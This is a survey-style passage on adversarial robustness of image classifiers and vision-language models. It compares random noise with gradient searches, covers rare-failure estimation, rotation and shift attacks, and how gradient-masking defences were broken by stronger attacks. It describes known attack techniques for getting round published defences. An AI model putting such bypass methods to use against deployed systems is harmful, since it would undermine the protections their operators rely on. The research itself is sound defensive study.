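Rossolini applied the measure to 2,000 random ImageNet validation images and four networks: ResNet-50, the wider and deeper WideResNet-101, the older VGG-16, and the vision transformer ViT-B. Each risk estimate used 256 draws per image. The table gives the results, averaged over images, for ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255 per pixel value.

| Search | Success rate | Risk at the reference value | κ at which the risk reaches 0.25 |
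|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-averaging search | 99.0% | 0.106 | 41 |
| FGSM, one step | 92.9% | 0.094 | 52 |
| MI-FGSM, ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 0.079 | 54 |
| PGN, which favours flat regions of the loss | 100% | 0.061 | 67 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 0.026 | 153 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 0.015 | 244 |

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the full budget in a single step. Its failures were about six times as likely to persist under the added noise as those of 20-step PGD, although researchers generally regard FGSM as a weak attack. For a quarter of the draws to cause an error, the noise had to point within about 58 degrees of the PGD direction, compared with about 82 degrees for FGSM. On the other three networks, 20-step PGD also had the lowest risk at the reference value, between 0.009 and 0.019.

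The attack settings may explain this. PGD took steps of 2/255 within a budget of 4/255, so it could reach the edge of the budget in two steps and use the other 18 to adjust the combination of pixel changes there. These adjustments cause errors on the images that are hardest to attack, but they are fitted to the gradient at the edge of the budget, and many of them probably work only in combination. Noise at the reference value contains only a small component in the searched direction, along with much unrelated change, so a finely adjusted combination loses most of its effect. FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, where each small change lowers the correct class's score more or less independently. Its direction is cruder and fails to cause an error on 7% of the images, but even a small component in that direction does some harm.

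Rossolini's noise-averaging search is designed to find broad failures. At each of its ten steps, it averages the gradient over ten noisy copies of the image, drawn around the current direction with κ = 100. That takes 100 gradient calculations, compared with 20 for the longer PGD run and one for FGSM. It leads the table partly because it optimizes nearly the same quantity that the table reports. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32, lowering κ from 100 to 10 made the search succeed less often but find broader failures. The success rate fell from 97.8% to 81%, and the risk rose from 0.056 to 0.067.

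The gap between noise and search comes partly from how the L-infinity norm measures size. Rescaling noise to a limit of 4/255 brings only its largest change up to that limit. Among 150,528 Gaussian draws, the largest is typically about 4.6 standard deviations, so the noise changes most pixels by less than a quarter as much as FGSM does. L2 budgets remove this imbalance. With an L2 budget of 1.0 on ResNet-50, the noise-averaging search had a risk of 0.128, FGSM 0.117 and 20-step PGD 0.053. The order is the same as under the L-infinity limit, but the noise-averaging search's lead over PGD shrinks from sevenfold to a little over twofold.

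Every row of the table describes the same network, so PGD's 0.015 is no evidence that ResNet-50 is safe under noise. A tester who ran only PGD would conclude that nearly all of the network's failures are narrow, although broader ones exist around the same images. The worst direction is at least as risky as any direction a search finds.

Rossolini also compared each image's risk with the network's confidence, the probability it gave to its answer on the unaltered image. At κ = 5 and a budget of 8/255, the network was unsure about most of the images with a risk near 1, and the noise almost never changed confident answers. At κ = 20, high risks also appeared among more confident answers, more so on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B, and at κ = 50 many confident answers had high risks. When confidence is low, two classes usually have similar scores, so a small change to the image can reverse their order.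 An average risk of 0.106 therefore probably mixes a minority of images that fail on most draws with a majority that hardly ever fail. Confidence could help an engineer find the images that are vulnerable to noise, but it gives little protection against a search that succeeds on nearly every image.

### Failure rates and worst cases

If nobody is choosing inputs to cause harm, the number of failures depends on how often the inputs that cause them occur. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving vehicle. Such a network will almost certainly make some errors, so a test that reports only whether an error exists cannot help the manufacturer decide whether the network is safe to deploy. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against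 naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) adds that perturbations found by search look random but exploit specific characteristics of the model, so resistance to them does not necessarily measure resistance to accidental changes.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) apply the objection to security. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need a change too small for people to notice, and found no compelling case. A common example in the literature is a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Knocking the sign over is easier and always works, and wind can do it too. An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. They call this the test set attack. A defence that resists small searched changes but causes more errors on ordinary inputs makes a model more vulnerable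 to this attack.

They also tested the digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled it in a median of six attempts. These lines leave the digit readable but change pixels by far more than 0.3.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this in a separate subsection. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of its input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that in most cases the volume is irrelevant. FGSM produces a single point for each image. That point has no volume, but on most undefended models it is very likely to be an error, and an attacker can find it every time. Gilmer and colleagues themselves cite an artificial dataset on which an adversary could reliably find errors even when the model's test error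 was below 10⁻⁸. Webb and colleagues accept that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how often failures occur.

A shift in the inputs, or very heavy use, can also make rare failures matter. Suppose that ordinary disturbances cause an error at a rate p, and that a share a of all uses involves some special cause with a failure rate s. The expected number of failures in N uses is

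N · [(1 − a)p + a·s].

The table applies this to a billion uses. The last two rows borrow Rossolini's ResNet-50 figures for noise that leans toward a searched direction.

| Conditions | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary disturbances, p = 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| Ordinary disturbances, p = 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| p = 10⁻⁹, and one use in a million comes from an attacker who always succeeds | about 1,000 |
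| p = 10⁻⁹, and one use in 10,000 has noise leaning toward the PGD direction | about 1,500 |
| p = 10⁻⁹, and one use in 10,000 has noise leaning toward the noise-averaging direction | about 10,600 |

At p = 10⁻⁶, a tester who makes 700,000 draws has a 50% chance of seeing no error. Even an error rate of one in a billion offers little reassurance if one user in a million is hostile, because attackers then cause about a thousand times as many failures as chance. The last two rows overstate the risk from natural noise, because the harmful direction is different for every image and there is no reason to expect an accidental disturbance to lean toward it each time.

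However, ordinary noise can be a larger problem than the worst case when it already causes many errors. Suppose mild noise overturns 2.4% of a network's correct answers, or about 24 million in a billion uses. An attacker who always succeeds would need to account for about 2.4% of all uses to cause as many errors. Moving 1% of uses to stronger noise that overturns 53% of the answers would add about five million errors. For such a network, an engineer who doesn't face a determined attacker would do better to reduce the failure rate and monitor the noise level than to remove the worst case.

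In general, attackers cause more failures than chance once their share of uses exceeds roughly p/s. By the same reasoning, a defence that raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by e and lowers the error rate under attack by g reduces total errors when attackers make up more than e/(e + g) of all uses. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce such a comparison for a defence called adversarial logit pairing, which made fewer errors than an undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure came from a 10-step search, and a stronger search that broke more of the defended answers would raise it. The formula also counts all failures equally, although an attacker can choose the ones that do the most damage.

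### Estimating very rare failures

When failures are rare, plain sampling becomes too expensive to measure their rate. Webb and colleagues borrowed a method from the study of rare events, adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones. It needs a score that is negative while the answer is right and reaches zero when it flips, such as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. In their main settings it works as follows:

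1. Draw 10,000 perturbations from the chosen noise distribution and score them all.
2. Set a threshold that the top tenth of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are again 10,000, then move each copy through 1,000 small random steps that preserve the noise distribution, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold in the same way until it reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

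Estimating a failure rate of one in a million takes about six rounds. Each round after the first requires around ten million runs of the model, so estimating a rate of 10⁻¹² takes roughly 110 million runs. Plain sampling would need a trillion draws to expect one such failure. Like an adaptive search, the method uses the model's responses to steer toward failure, but it also tracks how much it has discarded, so it still returns a probability.

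Webb and colleagues checked splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 stated properties and could not violate the other 328. Ten billion plain draws per property found no violation for eight of the rarest. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the others, typically in three seconds instead of three minutes. It also agreed with plain sampling on an image network with about two million parameters, wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. Splitting must stop at some minimum probability, because otherwise it would run forever on a network with no failures, so it can't detect failures rarer than that. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still builds on the same definition of failure probability.

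### Measures between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, place the two kinds of test at opposite ends of one scale. If ℓ is the loss on a randomly perturbed input, their measure is

(E[ℓ^q])^(1/q).

With q = 1, the measure is the average loss under noise. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and in the limit only the worst case counts. If the loss is 10 on one draw in a million and 0.1 on the rest, the measure is about 0.1 at q = 1, 2.5 at q = 10 and 8.7 at q = 100. Plain sampling would usually miss the rare large loss, so the estimate uses random walks that increasingly favour high-loss perturbations.

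They compared CIFAR-10 networks with three kinds of training, using a budget of 0.03 per pixel value. Lower numbers are better.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| On searched changes | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

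The network trained on searched changes is the worst of the three at q = 1, second to the network trained on noise at q = 10, and the best from q = 100 upward. The choice of network therefore depends on how heavily an engineer weights rare, large losses. But q is difficult to choose or interpret. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) both attribute this to the lack of a clear relationship between q and the robustness of the resulting model. A failure rate is easier to explain to someone who has to set a limit on it.

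Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, point out that a defence that removed 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image would have a worst-case accuracy of zero, the same as no defence. To measure their alternative, adversarial sparsity, they pick a random direction and find the smallest angle around it within which a search can still cause an error. They average this angle over 100 directions, using only images on which an unrestricted search succeeds. A larger angle suggests that harmful perturbations are scarcer.

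On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, the average angle was 0.180 radians (about 10 degrees) for an undefended ResNet-18 and 0.553 radians (about 32 degrees) after adversarial training. If the boundary were flat, the margin alone would determine these angles, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary. An angle of 0.180 would correspond to a margin of about 0.09, close to the distance at which Paiton and colleagues found that accuracy fell by nearly half. In such cases, measuring sparsity adds little to measuring the margin.

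Measuring how typical a worst-case failure is can distinguish between defences with the same worst-case accuracy. For an L-infinity budget, Olivier and Raj start with a random perturbation that changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed, then count how many values a search must be free to change to cause an error. The search needed about 57 values against the undefended network and 81 when the images were compressed as JPEGs, although a full search still defeated JPEG compression on every image. Under the L2 budget, JPEG compression did not help.

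*Adversarial sparsity* and failure rates both use a fixed perturbation size, as do standard evaluations. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) instead plots the share of inputs a model still gets right under search as the maximum perturbation size grows. The curve shows how quickly the model deteriorates, but every point on it is still a worst-case measure.

Worst-case tests may also be a useful guide to training, even where they are a poor guide to how often models fail. Zhang and colleagues' PRBench compares 229 models. In most cases, training on changes found by search improved accuracy under random noise more than methods designed for that purpose did. It also improved accuracy under search. Training for random noise did not bring the same gain under search, but it preserved more accuracy on unaltered images, and its results carried over better from the training data to new data. The pattern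 has exceptions, such as the digit network that Ford and colleagues found to be worse than an ordinary one under most kinds of noise.

### Searches that stay among realistic images

An image found by search may also be atypical because no natural process would produce it. Researchers call the set of images that a given process can produce its data manifold. Nobody can say exactly where the manifold of photographs ends, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built an artificial task with a precisely known manifold. Each image shows a curve, and the network must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A formula turns a list of 1,200 numbers into 100 points on the curve and then into an image of 60 by 60 pixels. A program can compute the correct answer for any list.

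They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million of these images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has, and it reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones. A PGD search over the pixels with an L2 budget of 0.15, which allows changes barely visible to people, cut accuracy to 12.86%. They then let the search change only the 1,200 numbers, which kept every image on the manifold of genuine curves, and recomputed the correct answer each time. Accuracy fell no lower than 94.8%.

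The two budgets can't be compared directly, because one limits changes to pixels and the other limits changes to the curve's formula. But Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes for the second budget, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and larger budgets did not help the search. Larger changes to the formula often changed the correct answer too, or made the curve easier to classify. The remaining errors tended to lie close to the true boundary between the classes, on curves that people also find ambiguous.

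They also tried the reverse, extending the manifold to cover the searched images. They trained a network on curves with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel. This noise has a length of about 4.8, compared with 0.15 for the search. The network's accuracy under the original pixel search was then 92.84%, a 92% reduction in errors. Even after this training, PGD was much more effective than random noise of the same length.

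On this task, most failures found by search lay outside anything the network had learned to classify. They could still occur in use, because sensor noise, lens faults and compression also move photographs off any clean manifold. Noise training may not carry over to natural images. At 120 by 120 pixels, with the search budget doubled to keep the change per pixel the same, accuracy after noise training fell to 88.52%. Photographs have many more pixel values, far fewer training examples and sometimes several valid labels. Kindermans and Staats expect that even a larger and cleaner ImageNet would leave adversarial examples.

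## Rotated and shifted images: a search space small enough for random sampling

Kindermans and Staats searched over the 1,200 numbers that defined each curve. A photograph taken at a slight tilt, with its subject off centre, differs from a straight, centred one in only three numbers: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. With so few numbers to vary, ten random draws can expose more failures than a long gradient search. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues showed this on three datasets in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, which they first posted in 2017 as *A rotation and a translation suffice* and published under its present title in 2019.

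They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. That is 3 pixels for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299. The models were a small convolutional network for the digits, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They ran four tests on each:

- **One random transformation**, with all three numbers drawn uniformly from the allowed ranges.
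- **The worst of ten random transformations.** The model's responses decide which of the ten counts, but do not influence the draws, so this is a repeated random test and not an adaptive search.
- **A gradient search**, which starts from a random transformation and takes 200 steps of PGD over the three numbers.
- **A grid** of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which makes 775 combinations.

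The table gives the accuracy of the networks with standard training.

| Dataset | Unaltered | One random | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

Ten random draws caused 81% of the grid's loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 63% on ImageNet and 35% on the digits. The gradient search caused 27% to 33% of that loss on all three. Even the grid gives only an upper limit on worst-case robustness, since it can miss failures between its points.

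Rotating or shifting an image pushes some of it out of the frame, which could have explained the errors. To check, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. Grid search still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

### Why the gradient search got stuck

A gradient search over angles and shifts moves in whichever direction raises the loss at the current setting. If the loss rises between 5 and 8 degrees and then falls, and the network makes no error until 20, a search that starts at 5 degrees stops at 8. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift, they found many such low peaks. The digit network's loss had fewer peaks, but it also had large flat regions where the gradient gives almost no direction. The angles that caused errors often formed several separate ranges.

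In pixel space, Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD reached similar losses from 100,000 starting points. The results probably differ because an image has thousands of pixel values, so the search can usually find another way to raise the loss when one direction stops helping. A rotation and shift are described by only three numbers, which leaves few ways past a low local maximum. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the 200 steps seem to have gained nothing, because the search started from a random transformation and did about as well as one. Ten random draws avoid this problem because each tries a separate transformation without having to improve on the last.

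### How many draws are enough

If failures fill a fraction q of the allowed transformations of an image, the chance that k independent draws find at least one is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

For small q, a 95% chance takes about 3/q draws, which is the 3/n rule read the other way round.

| Fraction of the space that fails, q | Chance that ten draws find a failure | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
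| 0.1 | 65% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 299 |
| 1/775 (one point on the grid) | 1.3% | about 2,300 |
| 10⁻³⁷ (the earlier example of pixel noise at a flat boundary) | 10⁻³⁶ | 3 × 10³⁷ |

Random pixel noise reaches a nearby error only if thousands of independent values line up, while a random transformation needs only three numbers to be roughly right (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift). Even a small rotation can change many pixels by a large amount, so the allowed range includes images that are far from the original in pixel space.

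The fraction q varies greatly from image to image. If every CIFAR-10 image had failed on the same 39% of transformations, only 0.7% of images would have survived ten draws, but 20% did. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives 1%, but 48% survived. The failures are therefore concentrated in some images, for which ten draws easily find a failure, while other images rarely or never fail.

For the digits, ten random draws were enough to show that the network had a problem with rotation, but they overestimated its worst-case accuracy by 47 percentage points. That is because 47% of all the digits failed somewhere on the grid without failing in the ten draws. Most of these must have failed on only a small fraction of the grid. Engstrom and colleagues found that about 10% of the correctly classified digits failed on at least a fifth of it.

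Random sampling is thus enough to find a fault when the tester can make several times 1/q draws and the draws cover the region where the failures lie. Having few parameters helps but does not guarantee success, since a three-parameter space can still contain a tiny region of failure. If the space is small enough, a grid is better at finding rare failures. Testing all 775 points on a grid always finds a single failing point, while 775 random draws from those points would find it only 63% of the time. Grids become impossible as parameters are added, since five values for each of a digit's 784 pixels would make about 10⁵⁴⁸ combinations.

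Other changes with few parameters also produce failures that are easy to find. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) tested Inception-v3, an image network, on three-dimensional objects in random positions. It reports that the network misclassified 83% of the sampled poses for all 15 four-wheeled vehicles, and that a turn of as little as 8 degrees could make it misclassify an object it had classified correctly. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), the same one-pixel change, applied to every image without any search, fooled networks 30% of the time.

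### Random proposals with and without feedback

When a tester changes pixels instead of angles, random proposals can still work if the tester uses the model's responses to decide which ones to keep. Suppose an image has 100 blocks, and the tester can make each one slightly brighter or slightly darker. In every block, one of the two settings moves the score toward an error. All blocks count equally, and the model's answer becomes wrong once 80 blocks have that setting. A tester who sets all the blocks at random gets 80 or more right about once in 1.8 billion draws.

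With feedback, the tester also starts with random settings, about 50 of them right. At each query, the tester gives a randomly chosen block a random setting and keeps the change only if the score moves closer to an error. This takes about 180 queries on average. If the tester kept every change, later changes would undo earlier ones, and the number of right settings would stay near 50.

Square Attack, the random search described earlier, works in much the same way on real networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it on 1,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 and allowing up to 10,000 queries per image. It failed on 0.3% of the images for Inception-v3 and on almost none for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Successful runs took an average of 197 queries on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16.

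The shape of the proposals also affects how many queries the attack needs. On ResNet-50, square changes took 73 queries on average, while changing the same number of scattered pixels, each brightened or darkened independently, took 401. Square Attack also avoids the weakness that gradient searches showed on rotations. On the digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained, with an L2 budget of 2.0, PGD from 100 starting points left accuracy at 59.8%, while one run of Square Attack cut it to 16.7%.

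Square Attack's median number of queries on VGG-16 was 1. Its first query is an image with random vertical stripes, made before the algorithm has received any feedback, so one random draw was enough to fool the network on at least half of the images. The calculation for pixel noise does not apply here because it assumed independent values. Every pixel in a stripe changes together, which reduces the number of independent choices and produces patterns to which convolutional networks are especially sensitive. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) found that single random draws of noise made of square tiles could fool ImageNet networks at some tile sizes, and that starting a search from such noise greatly reduced the number of queries.

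Software engineers have long used a related method called fuzzing, which feeds a program many randomly altered inputs to find bugs. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) applied it to neural networks in *TensorFuzz*. Their tool randomly changes stored inputs, runs the network on the results, and stores an altered input if the network's internal values are far from any already recorded. The search therefore favours inputs that produce new behaviour, whether or not they are closer to causing a failure. To measure what this feedback adds, they compared the tool with unguided random changes on three tasks.

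| Task | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Make a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation produce an invalid number | Succeeded in 10 of 10 runs | Failed in all 10 runs of 100,000 samples |
| Find digits on which the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a network disagree | Succeeded for 70% of the images tried | Found no new disagreements with the same number of changes |
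| Make a small language model produce unwanted text within 24 hours | Repeated words, and 6 of 10 banned words | Repeated words, and 1 of 10 banned words |

In the last task, unguided changes were enough to trigger the common failure, in which the model repeats itself, but they found few of the banned words, which were the rare failure. In the first task, a gradient search would be hard even to set up because, as Odena and Goodfellow point out, there is no obvious measure of how close an ordinary output is to an invalid number.

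DeepSearch, a fuzzer that moves pixels toward whichever end of their allowed range lowers the correct class's score, succeeded on 99.3% of ImageNet images with an average of 561 queries. Zhang and colleagues compared it only with other guided methods, so they have no measurements to support their warning about unguided fuzzing. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, reducing the number of choices by moving pixels in 4-by-4 blocks cut the average from 462 queries to 247.

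### Training on random transformations

If random draws find so many of the failures, training on random rotations and shifts might remove them. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, which made training about six times slower. They also tested networks trained to resist small pixel changes found by PGD. The table gives accuracy under the grid.

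| Training | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| On pixel changes found by PGD | 1.2% | 6.0% | not tested |
| On random transformations | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| On the worst of ten | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |

Training on random transformations nearly solved the problem for digits and helped a great deal on CIFAR-10, but barely changed the worst case on ImageNet. A tester who tried only one random transformation per image would have missed this, because the ImageNet network's accuracy on that test rose from 63.4% to 68.6%. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 76.0% to 66.0%. Training on the worst of ten random transformations avoided that loss and gave 73.2% under one random transformation. It probably helped more because each update uses a transformation that the network still handles badly, while the network often already gets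 a single random one right.

Resistance to small pixel changes did not carry over to rotations and shifts. The digit network trained on images altered by PGD did far worse under the grid search than the one with standard training.

Engstrom and colleagues also had networks classify several randomly transformed copies of each input and return the most common answer. Combined with training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, this raised accuracy under grid search to 98% on digits, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

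### Current vision models

Small shifts still affect networks newer than the ones in these experiments. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that moving an image by one pixel significantly changed its internal representation in leading models of the time for about 40% of test images. Their remedy selects which crop of the image the model sees. It reduced the share of images on which a one-pixel shift could fool the model to below 5%, but lowered accuracy by 1%.

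More recent studies test vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on images shifted horizontally by up to 16 pixels and images rotated 30 degrees either way. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on the small open model Qwen3-VL-2B. Both studies used fixed lists of changes rather than adaptive search.

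| Model and change | Share of altered images with a changed answer | Share of images whose answer changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shifts | 8% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, rotations | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, shifts | 7% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, rotations | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, shifts | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, rotations | 12.2% | 16.6% |

As with the older networks, the changes are concentrated in certain images. If all images were equally sensitive, eight shifts that each changed 8% of answers would affect 49% of images, but only 19% were affected. On those images, GPT-4o's answer changed on roughly four shifts in ten, so trying a few random shifts would reveal many of the sensitive images.

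Shifting or rotating an image can change a model's answer without introducing an error. On Qwen3-VL-2B, Wani and colleagues counted 694 cases in which a shift turned a right answer into a wrong one and 618 in which it did the opposite. Accuracy can therefore stay almost the same while many individual answers change. Some questions in the tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues depend on orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, so a rotation could change the correct answer. Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no less sensitive.

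Some recent models recognise rotation very well, but others do not. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 98.9% on photographs and 95.6% on sketches in a test with rotations of 10 to 90 degrees. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 52.1% and 52.7%, less than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 57.4% and 53.4%. A model that can recognise a rotation may still change its answer to another question when the picture is turned.

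## Defences that passed weak tests and failed stronger ones

The gradient search over rotations did badly because it got stuck, not because the networks were robust. Many proposed defences cause the same problem for searches that change pixels. They make the gradient flat, jagged or random, so PGD stalls and the network looks safe, although its nearest errors are as close as before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

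### How a gradient can mislead

Suppose a classifier's only input is x, the brightness of a pixel. Its score is x − 0.5, and it outputs "bright" if the score is zero or more. A pixel with brightness 0.535 has a margin of 0.035, so a budget of 0.05 is enough to change the output. The score has a slope of 1 everywhere, so PGD darkens the pixel and crosses the boundary in a few steps.

Adding a defence that rounds the score down to the nearest hundredth turns the score into a staircase. The score is 0.03 for every pixel value from 0.53 up to 0.54, so the slope there is zero. With no slope to follow, PGD stays at the original pixel, and the tester records the input as robust. But the rounding has not moved the boundary, so the margin is still 0.035.

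Uniform noise within the budget would cross the boundary in 15% of draws. With thousands of pixels, noise would rarely help, but a tester can compare the scores at two points further apart. The rounded score is 0.05 at 0.555 and 0.01 at 0.515. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by the distance of 0.04 gives the original slope of 1. Tramèr and colleagues make the same point about a network whose output scores are very finely rounded.

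A gradient can also point the wrong way. If a defence adds fine ripples to the score, the slope at any point follows the nearest ripple rather than the overall trend. If a defence changes the input or the network at random, each calculation gives a different gradient, so one step of the search may undo the previous one.

### Nine defences from 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences from papers accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper argued that its defence resisted attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. Attacks designed for these seven, which stayed within the limits each paper had set for attackers, broke six completely and one partly.

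Many of the defences add a preprocessing step that changes the image little but has no useful gradient. The attack includes this step when computing the network's output but skips it when computing the gradient. On the staircase, this means using the slope of the unrounded score. For random defences, the attack averages the gradient over several random draws before each change to the image.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original paper's tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
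|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from patches of clean images (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces an image with a more probable one nearby (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |

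The paper on random resizing called a search over many random choices "computationally impossible". Against a different random defence, which switches off parts of the network, averaging over ten draws at each step of the attack was enough to reduce accuracy to zero.

Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for the two defences without masked gradients, which were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.031, but only 30% when combined with thermometer encoding. The encoding had weakened the search used to generate training examples, so the network never learned to resist a stronger search.

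### Thirteen defences with better tests

Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. The share of papers that included a defence-aware attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below the claimed level. They needed only existing techniques, which suggests that the earlier evaluations had failed because researchers had chosen and tuned their attacks poorly.

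One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values it keeps, so the loss jumps up and down. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step of their attack. Accuracy fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16% on a CIFAR-10 network that also had adversarial training. Random noise alone could hardly have found these errors, but averaging over it gave the search a usable direction.

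Another defence, a group of networks trained to differ from one another, showed no obvious masking. The search in its original evaluation stopped too early, after ten small steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, extending the run to 250 steps cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then reduced accuracy to zero with a different search, which starts from a badly distorted image that the network already gets wrong and follows the boundary back toward the original.

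In a third case, random perturbations exposed a fault before PGD did. The defence was a digit classifier that draws some of its internal values at random. Running PGD for longer achieved little, but trying a few thousand random perturbations per image brought accuracy below 50%. The perturbations themselves didn't matter much, because the classifier got even unaltered digits wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until it failed. Tramèr and colleagues then aimed PGD at the one part of the score that mattered and reduced accuracy to below 5%.

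Some defences kept part of their accuracy under stronger attacks. One defence blends each input with random other images. Its accuracy was about 57% under the defence-aware attack in its original evaluation, but fell to 43.9% under a stronger one. The same network without the blending scored 42.5%, so the blending added only 1.4 percentage points.

### A detector built on random noise

The thirteen defences also included a method that uses random noise to detect searched inputs. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) reasoned that a searched perturbation is closely fitted to one image, so random noise should partly undo it and push the network's scores back toward the true class.

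Let y be the class that the network returns and z any other class, with scores f_y and f_z. The detector adds noise η to the input many times and measures the average change in the gap between the two scores:

g(x) = E[ (f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)) − (f_z(x) − f_y(x)) ].

Suppose a search has altered a photograph of a cat so that a network classifies it as a dog, with a score of 12 for "dog" and 9 for "cat". Adding random noise changes the average scores to 10 and 9.5. The "cat" score minus the "dog" score has risen from −3 to −0.5, a shift of 2.5 toward "cat". On an unaltered photograph of a dog, noise might change the scores from 12 and 4 to 11.5 and 4.2, a shift of only 0.7. The detector compares each shift with what is normal for that pair of classes and flags the input if any shift exceeds a threshold. The class with the most unusual shift is also a good guess at the correct answer.

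On a CIFAR-10 network, the detector flagged 99.1% of the images altered by PGD and 0.2% of clean ones. A version that also corrected the network's answers raised accuracy on the altered images from 2.6% to 92.7%. Roth and colleagues checked whether the detector was just picking out inputs near the decision boundary, and found that the altered images were slightly further from it than the originals.

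They also ran a defence-aware attack, which used PGD to raise the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. The detector still flagged 71.4% of the attacked images, along with 4.5% of clean ones, and the corrected answers were right 56.0% of the time. They concluded that even an attacker who knew about the detector could not evade it.

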